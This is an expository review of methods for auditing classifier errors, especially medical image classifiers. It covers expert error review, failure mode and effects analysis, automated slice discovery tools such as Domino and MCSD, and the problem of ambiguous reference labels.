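In error auditing, the expert reads the classifier's outputs, looks for a recognisable kind of case that it keeps getting wrong, and labels only the groups that look suspicious. This takes less work than labelling every group in advance, and the expert doesn't have to predict where the classifier will fail. For example, a radiologist who read the false negatives of a pneumothorax classifier noticed that many of the patients had no chest drain. Doctors insert a drain to treat a pneumothorax, so a patient who has one has already been diagnosed. A classifier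 that relies on drains will do worst on untreated patients, who need it most. Anyone could notice that drains and the label often occur together, but it takes medical knowledge to see that the drain is a consequence of the diagnosis and therefore useless for making it.

Error auditing is limited by what the auditor happens to notice. If a classifier misses all three cases of a dangerous variant in a test set, those errors may be scattered among a hundred others, and the auditor may not notice the pattern. A prepared list would catch them if it included the variant. The two methods miss different things, so it makes sense to use both, as the hip-fracture audit did. Its prepared list did not include bones deformed by other diseases, a group the radiologist thought of only after reading the errors.

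### Planning an audit

Inspecting errors is more useful if the reviewers have already decided which errors would matter. Engineers of aircraft, chemical plants and medical devices have a standard method for this called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Before testing a design, a team lists the ways it could fail, how likely each failure is and what it would lead to.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) made FMEA part of a five-stage audit for companies to run on their own AI products before release. The audit checks whether a product meets the company's ethical principles. One of the paper's two hypothetical examples is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. Liu and colleagues kept the five stages but used them to check whether a medical system is safe for patients.

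| Stage | Photo booth (Raji and colleagues) | Medical system (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ask whom the product will affect and how | State the intended use, the intended benefit and any outcome that must never happen |
| Mapping | Interview the engineers and begin the FMEA, which shows that the booth may fail people who smile differently, such as some autistic people | Map the software and the care around it, then rank the risks |
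| Artifact collection | Gather documents on the model and its data, including the fact that 77.8% of the training faces are 45 or younger | Gather the test data, earlier evaluations and access to the model |
| Testing | Try inputs that might confuse the detector | Analyse errors, test subgroups and try worst-case inputs |
| Reflection | Retrain on more varied faces, or let customers choose whether to use the feature | Retrain, move the threshold, add human checks, restrict use or withdraw the system |

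In the medical version, the mapping stage ends with a risk priority number for each possible failure. Engineers usually calculate it as a product:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Each factor is a score on a short scale, and the detection score is high when existing checks are unlikely to catch the failure in time. The auditors of the hip-fracture model scored severity from 1 (no injury and no intervention needed) to 4 (possible injury or death) and occurrence from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). They left out detection because hospital staff would have trouble catching most of the failures, so the detection scores would have been similar.

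Multiplying such scores can give very different failures the same number. A failure that might kill someone but happens at most twice a year gets 4 × 1 = 4, and so does a harmless one that happens several times a day. Liu and colleagues therefore warn that the number does not measure safety and that nobody should use it to set a cut-off for acceptable risk. It is meant to help decide what to examine first, since labelling a subgroup may take a specialist days. They also note that FMEA has problems with reproducibility and completeness, so a second team might rank the risks differently or list others.

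The scores depend on facts that people in the field are likely to know. Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*, studied a classifier called IGUANA, which sorts slides of bowel tissue into normal and abnormal. Its developers want it to report normal slides automatically. If it calls an abnormal slide normal, no pathologist will look at that slide. A false alarm only sends a healthy slide to a pathologist, who will correct the mistake. So the team reviewed only the false negatives. If a hospital used IGUANA to check slides after a pathologist had read them, a false negative would be less dangerous and the team might have chosen differently.

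### Reviewing the cases

Once the plan exists, experts can start reviewing individual decisions. Published audits often take only some of the steps in a thorough review. The invented fracture classifier, which missed 20 of the 50 fractures among 1,000 X-rays and raised 10 false alarms, can illustrate these steps.

**Choosing the cases.** All 30 errors go in, but they are not enough. X-rays that scored just above or below the threshold are worth including because a small change in the image or the model could flip the decision. So are those on which a second model disagrees, because at least one of the two must be wrong. If the second model is right, the case may even reveal a mistake that the classifier shares with the label. The reviewers also need a random sample of the remaining decisions for comparison. Suppose that 9 of the 20 missed fractures are in limbs that were in plaster. That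 means little until one knows how many of the 30 detected fractures were in plaster too. (The random part of the sample is also the only part that can give an error rate without further correction.)

On the first reading, radiologists should see the X-ray and whatever else a doctor would know about the patient, but not the classifier's answer or the existing label, because seeing an answer can sway their judgment. Mixing the errors with correct decisions also helps, because otherwise reviewers know that the classifier got every case wrong. Evans and colleagues did not hide the original diagnosis, so their reviewers' agreement with it is less informative.

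The blinding has to end at some point, because nobody can find a pattern in the errors without knowing which cases are errors. It protects the new labels, so the reviewers should record those before it ends.

In the bowel study, a consultant pathologist and a trainee independently examined every missed slide and wrote down a specific diagnosis, then looked again at the slides on which they differed. Audits by one person are weaker. For *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* (2026), a study of software that writes chest X-ray reports, one radiologist read 100 cases and identified several kinds of serious failure, including findings on the wrong side of the body. The researchers present the list as a source of hypotheses because no second reader checked it. The hip-fracture audit also lacked an independent check, because the radiologist who looked for patterns in the errors had helped develop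 the model.

This step may also show that some apparent errors are not real errors. Evans and colleagues began with 230 false negatives and removed 10, either because the tissue came from the small intestine, which IGUANA isn't meant to assess, or because someone had recorded a normal slide as abnormal. In other cases the experts will still disagree, and it is better to mark these as ambiguous than to force a decision. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* (2026) lists reviewer disagreement as a separate category in its error table. It was the largest category, affecting 28 of 300 patient charts, compared with 22 in which the software had failed to extract information correctly.

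For each confirmed error, the reviewers record what kind of case it was and how the error would have affected the patient. Evans and colleagues took their severity scale from the Royal College of Pathologists, which uses it to review mistakes by human pathologists. Its five levels are no impact on care, a delay of less than three months, a delay of more than three months, moderate harm, and major harm, such as the loss of an organ's function or death. The clinicians scored each miss using the patient's records. For example, a missed sign of inflammation did no harm if another sample from the same examination showed it, or if the patient was already on the right treatment. The clinicians judged that most of IGUANA's misses would not have affected the patient.

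A useful failure mode specifies a condition that someone else can check on a new case without knowing the classifier's answer. "Misses subtle fractures" does not qualify, because a radiologist who knows that the classifier missed a fracture may call it subtle for that reason. In *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays* (2025), radiologists described many missed findings as "subtle", "small" or "doubtful". These descriptions may be fair, but readers can't use them to count how many subtle findings the software caught.

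In the invented example, the radiologists notice two groups that anyone can check: 9 of the missed fractures are in plaster, and 5 are of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. They then go through all 50 fractures, including the detected ones, and label those in either group. No fracture belongs to both.

| Group | Fractures | Missed | Recall | Likely harm from a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In plaster | 12 | 9 | 0.25 | Little, because doctors already know about the fracture |
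| Scaphoid | 6 | 5 | 0.17 | Serious, because an untreated scaphoid may not heal |
| All others | 32 | 6 | 0.81 | Varies |

Plaster accounts for more of the errors, so an engineer trying to raise the overall score would start there, but a radiologist would start with the scaphoid and ask where its labels came from. A fresh break in this bone may not show on the first X-ray, in which case the classifier could not have detected it.

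**Testing on fresh cases.** The reviewer noticed the failure mode in the six scaphoid fractures, so those cases can't also be used to confirm it. In any set of 50 fractures, the classifier will do badly on some small group by chance, and a reviewer who looks for such groups will find one. Suppose the hospital collects 40 new scaphoid fractures and 40 other new wrist fractures, and the classifier misses 22 of the scaphoid fractures (recall 0.45) and 9 of the others (recall 0.78). The gap is smaller than in the original test set, as expected when the reviewer has picked the group that looked worst, but it is too large to attribute to chance.

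The hip-fracture audit did not go this far. The team found only six cases with deformed bones. Anticipating the objection that such small numbers are unreliable, they wrote that they aimed to discover possible sources of poor performance rather than to demonstrate a statistically robust effect. That is a fair defence, but it means that such an audit produces suspicions, which Liu and colleagues agree should be confirmed in a larger sample.

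If the scaphoid failure is real, the hospital could ask the developer to retrain the model, lower the threshold for wrist X-rays, or send them all straight to a radiologist. The last option is the quickest, but Liu and colleagues point out that excluding a group from a system can leave its members with worse care than everyone else. Whether that would happen here depends on how long patients wait for a radiologist, which isn't recorded in the test set but which the staff will know.

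### Time, people and tools

Raji and colleagues describe auditing as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and they consider the slowness a benefit in an industry that releases products quickly. This slowness is also the main practical objection to having experts inspect errors. The hip-fracture team limited its comparison with human readers to 400 X-rays because it could not reasonably ask busy doctors to read more. A subgroup that makes up 1% of cases would have about four X-rays in a sample of that size.

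It is also unclear who should do the work. Liu and colleagues leave the question open, noting that an audit requires both clinical and computing skills and that medical schools don't teach the combination. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has recommended that imaging departments appoint a radiologist to audit their AI systems regularly, but few radiologists have the training. A company's own auditors have full access to its model but share their employer's interests, and Raji and colleagues worry that internal audits could turn into reputation management. Outside auditors are freer to criticise, but they can often see only the model's outputs. Liu and colleagues think an auditor who can run new cases through the model still gets most of the benefit of full access.

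Software can reduce some of the labour. Doknic, Möller and Kralj (2025) built *MLMC*, a web tool for classifiers that can give an item several labels at once. A confusion matrix handles such classifiers badly because it needs a row and a column for every combination of labels. In a set of short sound recordings with only seven labels, 80 combinations occurred, so the matrix would have 6,400 cells. MLMC instead shows the F1 of each label, a plot of precision against recall, and a grid of how closely the classifiers agree with one another. It also lists each text, picture or recording next to the labels that every classifier gave it. A user can click on a label with a poor score and go straight to the items with that label.

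In a trial, six students and doctoral candidates answered 29 of 30 questions correctly with MLMC, and none took more than five minutes in total. With a confusion matrix in a spreadsheet, the same people got 19 right and took between 12 and 38 minutes. But the questions were about scores and error counts, such as which label had the most errors, and the researchers had switched off the list of individual items to make the comparison fair. The trial therefore shows that people can find a weak label faster with MLMC, but it did not test whether the tool helps a specialist see why the label is weak. The two "domain experts" who advised on the design were researchers who build classifiers, one for scientific papers and one for bird sounds, and were chosen for that experience rather than for knowledge of the subject matter.

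### What reporting guidelines require

According to Liu and colleagues, two guidelines for clinical trials of medical AI, SPIRIT-AI for protocols and CONSORT-AI for results, make an analysis of errors a minimum requirement. But most medical classifiers never reach a trial. The usual evidence is a diagnostic accuracy study, which compares the classifier's answers with reference labels. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, published by Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues in September 2025, lists what such studies should report.

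Several items in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* would help a reader judge an expert review. Authors should report who labelled the data, how experienced those people were, and whether those who set the reference standard could see the classifier's answers. Error analysis is optional, since item 23 covers its details only "if undertaken". In one completed copy, from a study that classified sound recordings, the authors left the space beside that item blank. A manufacturer can also compute the subgroup results in the FDA's January 2025 draft without anyone examining individual errors.

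## The view that software should search for the errors

The team that audited the hip-fracture classifier could not reasonably ask its doctors to read more than 400 X-rays. Software can go through far more. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used a program to sort 22,281 chest X-rays into 15 groups, then computed a classifier's accuracy in each. A radiologist reading one X-ray a minute would need about 46 eight-hour days to read them all.

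Researchers call this kind of search slice discovery, where a "slice" is a group of cases that share some characteristic. Its advocates also doubt that people notice the right things. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe manual inspection as slow and open to confirmation bias. Lists of subgroups drawn up in advance can also miss the groups where a classifier does worst. The X-rays in the study by Bissoto and colleagues come with more than 80 recorded facts about the patient and the image, far more than most hospitals could supply. Accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across 17 groups defined by such facts, but from 0.61 to 0.92 across the groups the software found.

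An expert review also goes out of date when the developer retrains the model. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which fixing one weakness often made others worse, so ideally someone would repeat the whole review after every update. Few hospitals could do that, but rerunning a program takes little effort. *CASPER* (2026) automates retesting for systems built on language models, choosing which groups of cases to test first after a change. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) removes the reference labels from the grouping step, so that a hospital could sort new X-rays that nobody has labelled. The hospital would still need labels for a sample from each group to learn how often the classifier is wrong there.

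### From cases to groups

A search has four steps: represent each case as a vector, group the cases, rank the groups and describe them. The invented fracture classifier again serves as an example.

A vector here is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from an X-ray. Similar images get similar numbers, so the distance between two vectors measures how alike two X-rays are. The network can be the classifier itself or a separate one such as CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures and their captions. On ordinary photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues recovered known weaknesses much better with vectors from a separate network than with the classifier's own. The difference was much smaller when the classifier had learned a shortcut like the chest drain, because its own vectors must then include information about the drain.

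The next step is to group the X-rays. Ordinary clustering puts similar X-rays together whether or not the classifier got them right, so it might produce a group of wrists and a group of ankles, both with average error rates. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that adding the classifier's error on each case to the vector as one more number, then clustering as before, often fails to fix this, probably because the other numbers outweigh the error. Suppose a vector has 128 numbers, all scaled to the same spread as the error. Each number then contributes equally, on average, to the squared distance between two unrelated X-rays, so the error accounts for 1/129 of that squared distance.

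Domino uses an error-aware mixture model instead. It assumes that every case comes from one of several groups, and it adjusts the groups until they make the observed data as probable as possible. The quantity it maximises is

log-likelihood = sum over cases i of log [ sum over groups j of P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ ]

P(Sⱼ) is the share of all cases in group j. The second term measures how well the vector zᵢ fits the group, whose vectors follow a bell-shaped distribution around their average. The last two terms are the share of the group that has the same label as case i (yᵢ) and the share that has the same prediction (ŷᵢ). Missed fractures all have a "fracture" label and a "no fracture" prediction, and the likelihood rises when cases with that combination share a group, even though the formula has no separate term for errors.

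The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to the vectors. If γ is zero, the formula reduces to plain clustering. A missed fracture that could go into either of two equally large groups illustrates what larger values do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "fracture" | 90% | 90% |
| Classified as "fracture" | 20% | 90% |
| Label term × prediction term for a missed fracture | 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 | 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 |

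With γ = 1, the label and prediction favour group A by 8 to 1. Domino shortens long vectors to 128 numbers, and the fit of a vector is a product of 128 factors, one for each number, so an X-ray that fitted group B 1.6% better on every number would cancel this advantage. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10, which raises the odds to 8¹⁰, or about a billion to one. The X-ray would then have to fit group B about 18% better on every number to cancel it. A high γ produces groups with more errors, but their members may have less in common, so the researchers advise users to lower γ when the groups look incoherent.

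To fit the model, the software starts with rough groups, each drawn mostly from one cell of the confusion matrix. It calculates the probability that each case belongs to each group, re-estimates the groups from those probabilities, and repeats the two steps.

Domino fits 25 groups and ranks them by the gap between labels and predictions, summed over the classes. The gap is |0.20 − 0.90| + |0.80 − 0.10| = 1.4 for group A and 0 for group B. A group in which every decision was wrong, half of them misses and half false alarms, would also have a gap of 0, but Domino makes such a group less likely by starting from the cells of the confusion matrix. PlaneSpot, by Plumb and colleagues, ranks groups by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors.

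Any such ranking can mislead, because the software picked the cases partly because the classifier got them wrong. Plumb and colleagues imagine a classifier that correctly classifies 90% of pictures of "zebras with people". If a search returns only the other 10%, the user may conclude that the classifier always fails on zebras with people. As with the scaphoid fractures, measuring the error rate on fresh cases corrects this.

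The final step describes each group in words. CLIP gives phrases and pictures comparable vectors, so Domino can match one to the other. It takes the average vector of a group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase that best matches the result. If the group is mostly fractures, the subtraction removes what all fractures have in common. In tests on photographs, Domino ranked the right name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases for 35% to 41% of the groups, depending on the kind of weakness.

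### Planted groups and real ones

Nobody has a full list of a real classifier's weaknesses, so researchers plant some and check whether the software finds them. Eyuboglu and colleagues made one kind of case rare in the training data, made it occur together with the label (as drains do with pneumothorax), or gave it wrong labels. They built 1,235 tests this way from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity.

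The usual measure of success is precision-at-10. The software lists the ten cases that belong most clearly to a group it has found, and

precision-at-10 = (number of the ten that belong to the planted group) / 10

If the software finds several groups, only the one that best matches the planted group counts. Domino identified the planted group in 36% of the tests, as judged by a threshold on precision, and earlier methods did so in no more than 23%.

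Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, improved on this with MCSD, a method that links each case to its nearest neighbours, then chooses a set of cases, up to a fixed size, that maximises the total error plus a bonus for every link inside the set. They compared the methods on a public benchmark built by Domino's developers.

| Average precision-at-10 | Correlated with the label | Rare in training | Wrongly labelled |
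|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

Even with MCSD, about four or five of the ten cases come from outside the planted group. For photographs with a planted correlation, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that sorting the cases by cell of the confusion matrix worked better than Domino's mixture model. This makes sense, since many of the pneumothorax classifier's false negatives were patients without drains, and reading the false negatives was enough to find that group.

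Real weaknesses are likely to be harder to find than planted ones. A benchmark typically plants one weakness per classifier, and it must be something the database records. Plumb and colleagues planted one, two or three weaknesses using computer-drawn pictures of simple shapes, and all four methods they tried did worse as the number rose. When they moved to real photographs, the share of planted groups found fell from 0.64 to 0.38 for Domino and from 0.88 to 0.48 for PlaneSpot, even though they had lowered the overlap required to count a group as found from 80% to 50%. Narrow groups such as "elephants with people" were harder to find than broad ones such as "zebras", and a rare variant of a disease is more like a narrow group.

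Precision-at-10 also suits small groups badly. The hip-fracture audit found six cases of deformed bone, on which a perfect search would score at most 0.6. The measure also does not penalise false alarms, meaning groups on which the classifier actually does well. False alarms are hard to identify in real data, because an unfamiliar group may be a weakness that nobody had noticed. *HiBug2* (2025) states that "Error slices have no ground truths." Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), who tested such software with human users in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, add that benchmarks keep reusing the same few errors that somebody has already annotated.

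Planted groups can make the software look worse than it is, because a search that misses the planted group may have found a real weakness instead, and the benchmark counts this as a failure. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also ran tests on simulated classifiers whose errors outside the planted group were random.

### What a search finds in real X-rays

Even when there are no planted groups to recover, researchers can test whether accuracy differs between the groups and whether their members have anything in common. Bissoto and colleagues studied a classifier for detecting enlarged hearts in 2026. Its accuracy in 11 of the 15 groups differed significantly from its accuracy on the remaining X-rays.

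The group with the lowest accuracy in the study had an accuracy of 0.61, recall of 0.98 and specificity of 0.02, which means the classifier labelled nearly every X-ray in it positive. The software had used the classifier's predictions to form the groups, and any group made up of positive predictions will have high recall and almost no specificity. Precision, a fairer comparison, was about 0.61 in this group and, by a rough calculation from the published figures, about 0.6 in the whole test set. The group's low accuracy is therefore due more to how the software formed it than to a kind of patient on whom the classifier does badly.

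Some of the other groups are more informative. The classifier's accuracy was 0.76 on one that stood out for its pacemakers. In two groups of patients with tubes and other support devices, it caught 39% and 15% of the enlarged hearts. The groups' records were similar and did not explain the difference, and the researchers suggest that domain experts investigate such cases. The 2025 study found 738 skin lesions, about 1% of the test set, on which a classifier was right 5% of the time. Only 17 of them were malignant, so nearly all of the errors must have been false alarms. Here too, the predictions had helped to form the group.

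Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a search can give developers a false sense of security about groups it fails to find. They want developers to keep running standard tests on representative, accurately labelled data.

### Better descriptions

A group is of little use until someone can say what its members share, and much of the recent work uses language models for this. *HiBug2* describes objects in photographs with tags, such as "white" for colour and "sitting" for pose, and searches for combinations of tags that go with errors. According to *GH-ESD* (2025), the tags come from a model that handles both pictures and text. Fixing one group in *HiBug2* also improved performance on groups that shared a tag with it, so the groups are not separate faults. LADDER, as summarised in *CASPER*, compares the average vector of the correctly classified pictures in a class with that of the misclassified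 ones, and retrieves sentences that match the difference. *GH-ESD* itself tests statistically whether each candidate pattern affects performance.

In medicine, the words can come from reports that doctors have already written. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, extended Domino to vectors that combine a chest X-ray with its report and technical records. Their software scores each word by how characteristic it is of the reports in an error group, then subtracts the word's score for correctly classified cases of the same class. When they planted a weakness involving support devices, the words that stood out included "tube" and "line". When they planted one involving frontal X-rays, the word was "portable". A radiologist would see at once that "portable" indicates a frontal view, but a programmer might discard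 the word as irrelevant.

The extra sources did not always help. In one test, the planted group consisted of X-rays taken from the side. The technical records contain this information, and the records alone reached a precision-at-10 of 0.91, against 0.62 for images alone. In another test, with wrongly labelled cases, the records alone reached 0.36, and more than half of the runs produced no valid group. Images alone reached 0.67, no better than treating all the errors as a single group.

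Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object to descriptions from a separate language model. Such a model has no connection to how the classifier reached its answer, so its description may fit the pictures but miss the cause of the errors. They work with concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" and then choose a class from those predictions, so a wrong answer can usually be traced to a wrong concept. CB-SLICE finds the concepts that would change the answers most if switched on or off, groups the misclassified cases by their scores on these concepts, and names each group after the concepts that most affect membership. Because nobody has time to study every group, it also ranks them by how similar their members are and how consistently the classifier gives those members the same wrong answer.

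This ties the explanation to the classifier, but only if the developer has built the classifier as a concept bottleneck model. CB-SLICE can also name errors only with concepts on its list. If "plaster" is not on the list, CB-SLICE cannot report that the classifier misses fractures in plaster.

### Missing records and suppressed differences

Hospitals often lack the records that a subgroup test needs. CAPRA predicts characteristics such as age band or image quality from the image itself, then corrects the predicted probabilities using a small set of cases that have records. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Beyond Metadata* on photographs of the retina and skin lesions, and on chest X-rays. With CAPRA, a hospital could estimate how a classifier performs on badly focused photographs even if nobody had marked which ones were out of focus. Every group has a plain name, but someone must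 choose the characteristics in advance.

In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) raise a more basic objection to most of these methods. Training makes a neural network insensitive to nuisance differences between images, such as how a machine acquired them. The network's vectors may then contain little information about the differences that cause it to fail, and clustering cannot recover that information.

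Their alternative groups X-rays whose frequency profiles have a similar shape, without using a network's vectors. The software computes a profile by using a Fourier transform to separate an image into coarse and fine patterns, then averaging their strength at each level of fineness. Blur weakens the fine end of the profile, and sensor noise strengthens it.

The researchers trained classifiers on one collection of chest X-rays and tested them on four. AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same sizes and label mix, sometimes nearly twice as much. That test pooled collections from different hospitals, so the groups may partly have separated X-rays by hospital. But when the researchers searched each of the three collections not used for training separately, they also found groups with much lower AUC in almost every case. The classifiers often did worse on X-rays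 with unusual profiles than on the rest, although in a few tests they did better.

The objection is partly right. A difference that a network suppressed completely could not affect its answers, but blur, for example, could wipe out a faint sign of disease and leave a vector like that of a healthy chest. This is a bigger worry for methods that use the classifier's own vectors than for those that use an outside network. Bissoto and colleagues used CLIP, an outside network, and the characteristics most strongly linked to their groups concerned how the hospital took the X-ray, such as from the front or the side. CLIP's vectors therefore retain some acquisition differences, but those are obvious to the eye, and the vectors may not retain differences in blur and noise as well.

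Neither visible features nor demographics readily explained the spectral groups, so an expert reading the images would probably never have found them. This supports using software to search for errors. But a radiologist can do little about an unusual frequency profile unless an engineer can trace it to a particular machine or setting.

### Asking a person about a few cases

Active slice discovery puts a person back into the search but requires much less work than a full review. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north, and it wrongly answered Montreal. If the model tends to place colder cities further north, it should make similar mistakes elsewhere, and it did when it said that Paris is south of Ulaanbaatar. In the researchers' method, the software proposes cases that might fit a pattern,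 an annotator says whether each one does, and the software uses the answers to choose the next cases.

They tested this on a collection of online comments used to train toxicity classifiers, in which people had already marked the groups. Asking about the cases where the software was least certain worked best, and reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available group labels. For example, 250 of 12,504 labels were enough to identify the comments tagged "disagree" with 85.8% accuracy. Groups defined by identity, such as comments about women or Christians, were easier to learn than groups defined by reactions, such as "disagree" or "sad", perhaps because comments about the same identity share more vocabulary.

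Accuracy can look high when few comments belong to a group. The groups also existed before the search began, and an annotator who can confirm that two errors are the same mistake has already recognised the pattern. The method saves a great deal of labelling, but it still needs someone who understands the errors.

### Rules for confused classes

Software can also help when a classifier keeps mixing up two labelled classes, as Claude did with the dispute resolution categories in the case-law study. In *From Confusion to Clarity*, Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026) use language models both to classify texts and to write rules for telling similar classes apart. One of their datasets sorts products from the online shop Flipkart into 351 categories. A model can't infer from general knowledge how a particular shop separates "Women's Western Wear" from "Women's Ethnic Wear".

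The software first runs the classifier on training data and counts how often the classifier mistakes each class for each other class. It keeps the smallest set of confused pairs that covers at least 75% of the errors. For every misclassified text in those pairs, a language model identifies what in the text points to the correct class. The model then condenses the observations about each confusion into one rule, and merges the two rules if the classifier mistakes each class for the other. When a new product arrives, the classifier gets a shortlist of likely classes, the classes it tends to confuse with them, and the relevant rules.

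On Flipkart's most fine-grained categories, macro-F1 was 76.7, compared with 72.3 for the best alternative that left the classifier's weights unchanged. On 100 types of legal provision, the gain was only about one point. The Flipkart results also show why the rules are necessary. Adding the confusable categories put the right answer on the shortlist for 98.1% of products, up from 86%. But it also gave the model more wrong answers to choose from, and the share of products for which the model passed over a correct answer on the shortlist rose from 15.5% to 21.9%. The rules reduced that share to 17.1%.

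A conventional classifier trained on the same data had a higher macro-F1, 81.7, when the labels were clean. When the researchers replaced 20% of the training labels, its score fell to 61.0, while the score of the method with rules fell only to 72.1.

Gupta and colleagues also checked 50 of the rules. On average, the three of them accepted 87.3%, and they recommend that a domain expert approve the rules where mistakes would have serious consequences. The expert would also have to check the labels, because the model writes each rule to explain why the label was right and the classifier wrong. If annotators separated two classes inconsistently, the model may invent a distinction that does not exist.

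## The view that borderline cases have no single correct label

Metrics, expert review and automated search all depend on comparing a classifier's answers with reference labels. A fourth group of researchers objects that on a disputed case there may be no correct answer to compare with. If three radiologists call an X-ray abnormal and two call it normal, the test set usually records "abnormal". A classifier that answers "normal" is then counted as wrong, although two of the five radiologists agree with it.

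*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues for a strong version of this view. Its example is counting cell types in bone marrow, where trained pathologists can disagree enough to matter for the patient. The paper calls the resulting label "a contingent social artifact", so 94% accuracy against such labels does not mean the classifier is right about 94% of patients.

The majority vote of five radiologists is also a weak guide to what the profession thinks. Suppose 60% of all radiologists would call an X-ray abnormal. A panel of five picked at random would still vote "normal" 32% of the time, and two such panels would give the X-ray opposite labels 43% of the time. The classifier's score then depends partly on who sat on the panel. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) cites a study of breast tissue in which the choice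 of panel strongly affected the score.

The argument also applies to expert review. If a reviewer reads the disputed X-ray and overrules the label, the three-to-two vote becomes a three-to-three tie.

Raters can disagree about a borderline case without any of them being careless. *Representing and Detecting Label Ambiguity in IMU-Based Exercise Evaluation* (Spilz, Oppel and Munz, 2026) studies software that grades physiotherapy exercises from motion sensors. One criterion for a deep squat is that the thigh bone drops below the horizontal. Raters judge this by eye, and the criterion does not specify which points on the leg to use, so each rater applies a slightly different threshold. The researchers simulate 100 raters whose thresholds for any angle follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. With that spread, a squat 10 degrees past the average threshold would satisfy about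 98% of raters, and one 2 degrees past it would satisfy about 66%. A stricter definition could settle the second squat, but without one, neither group of raters is wrong.

### The coin-toss model

Elangovan and colleagues work out what such disputes do to a score by treating an expert as a biased coin. They make three assumptions:

1. The reference label is the majority vote of people with the relevant training.
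2. Another expert picks the majority label with probability p, which equals the share of the panel that voted for it. For a three-to-two split, p is 0.6.
3. An expert's answer on one case does not affect the answer on another.

An expert who reads N cases will then match about pN of the labels, so expected accuracy is simply p. For F1, let m be the share of cases with a positive label. The expected counts are

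TP = mNp, FN = mN(1 − p), FP = (1 − m)N(1 − p)

Putting these into the formula for F1 and cancelling N gives

expected F1 = 2mp / (2mp + m(1 − p) + (1 − m)(1 − p)) = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

If p is 0.9 and half the cases are positive, expected F1 is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10) = 0.90. If only a tenth are positive, it is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.10) = 0.64, and if one in a hundred is positive, it is 0.15. The expert agrees with colleagues equally often in all three situations, so a low F1 on a rare finding is weak evidence that the expert lacks skill.

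Under this model, it is also hard for anyone to score well on disputed cases. With p = 0.6, an expert who reads 100 cases has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching at least 80 of the labels, compared with a 99% chance when p = 0.9. As p approaches 0.5, the expert's expected score approaches that of random guessing. A company that tests its software on such cases could find that the software does about as well as doctors and conclude that it has reached expert level, even though random guessing would have scored nearly as well.

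Elangovan and colleagues apply the same limit to software, expecting about 60% accuracy when p is 0.6 "regardless of whether humans or machines are classifying data". This goes too far, because a classifier can give the majority label every time. If 60% of radiologists would call an X-ray abnormal, a classifier that always labels it abnormal will agree with 60% of them. Two radiologists picked at random will agree with each other only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Software can therefore score higher than the average expert on disputed cases without being any better at detecting the disease.

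### Radiologists and models on the same X-rays

Elangovan and colleagues tested their model on 500 chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection. Five radiologists had supplied yes-or-no reference labels for nine findings. The researchers compared those labels with the answers of three other radiologists and four general-purpose AI models (GPT-5.1 and three versions of Gemini), and split the results by how many of the first five radiologists had agreed.

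When the five were unanimous, the three other radiologists had an average accuracy of 0.95. Their F1 averaged about 0.89 on findings with at least 10% positives, and 0.71 when the four rarer findings were included. When the five split three to two, average accuracy was 0.63, close to the predicted 0.60, and average F1 was 0.55. The coin-toss model therefore describes the radiologists fairly well.

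The most striking comparison with the software is for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The models in the table are Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1.

| Vote of the five radiologists | X-rays | F1, other radiologists | F1, models | Accuracy, other radiologists | Accuracy, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five to none | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Four to one | 105 | 0.93 | 0.85–0.86 | 0.90 | 0.76–0.77 |
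| Three to two | 50 | 0.72 | 0.74–0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60–0.62 |

The radiologists' F1 is 22 points higher than the models' on the unanimous X-rays but slightly lower on the disputed ones. This reversal is partly an effect of the metric. Of the 50 disputed X-rays, 58% had a positive label, so a program that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.73, which is also higher than the radiologists' score. On accuracy, the radiologists still lead by 5 to 7 points on the disputed X-rays, down from 26 on the unanimous ones.

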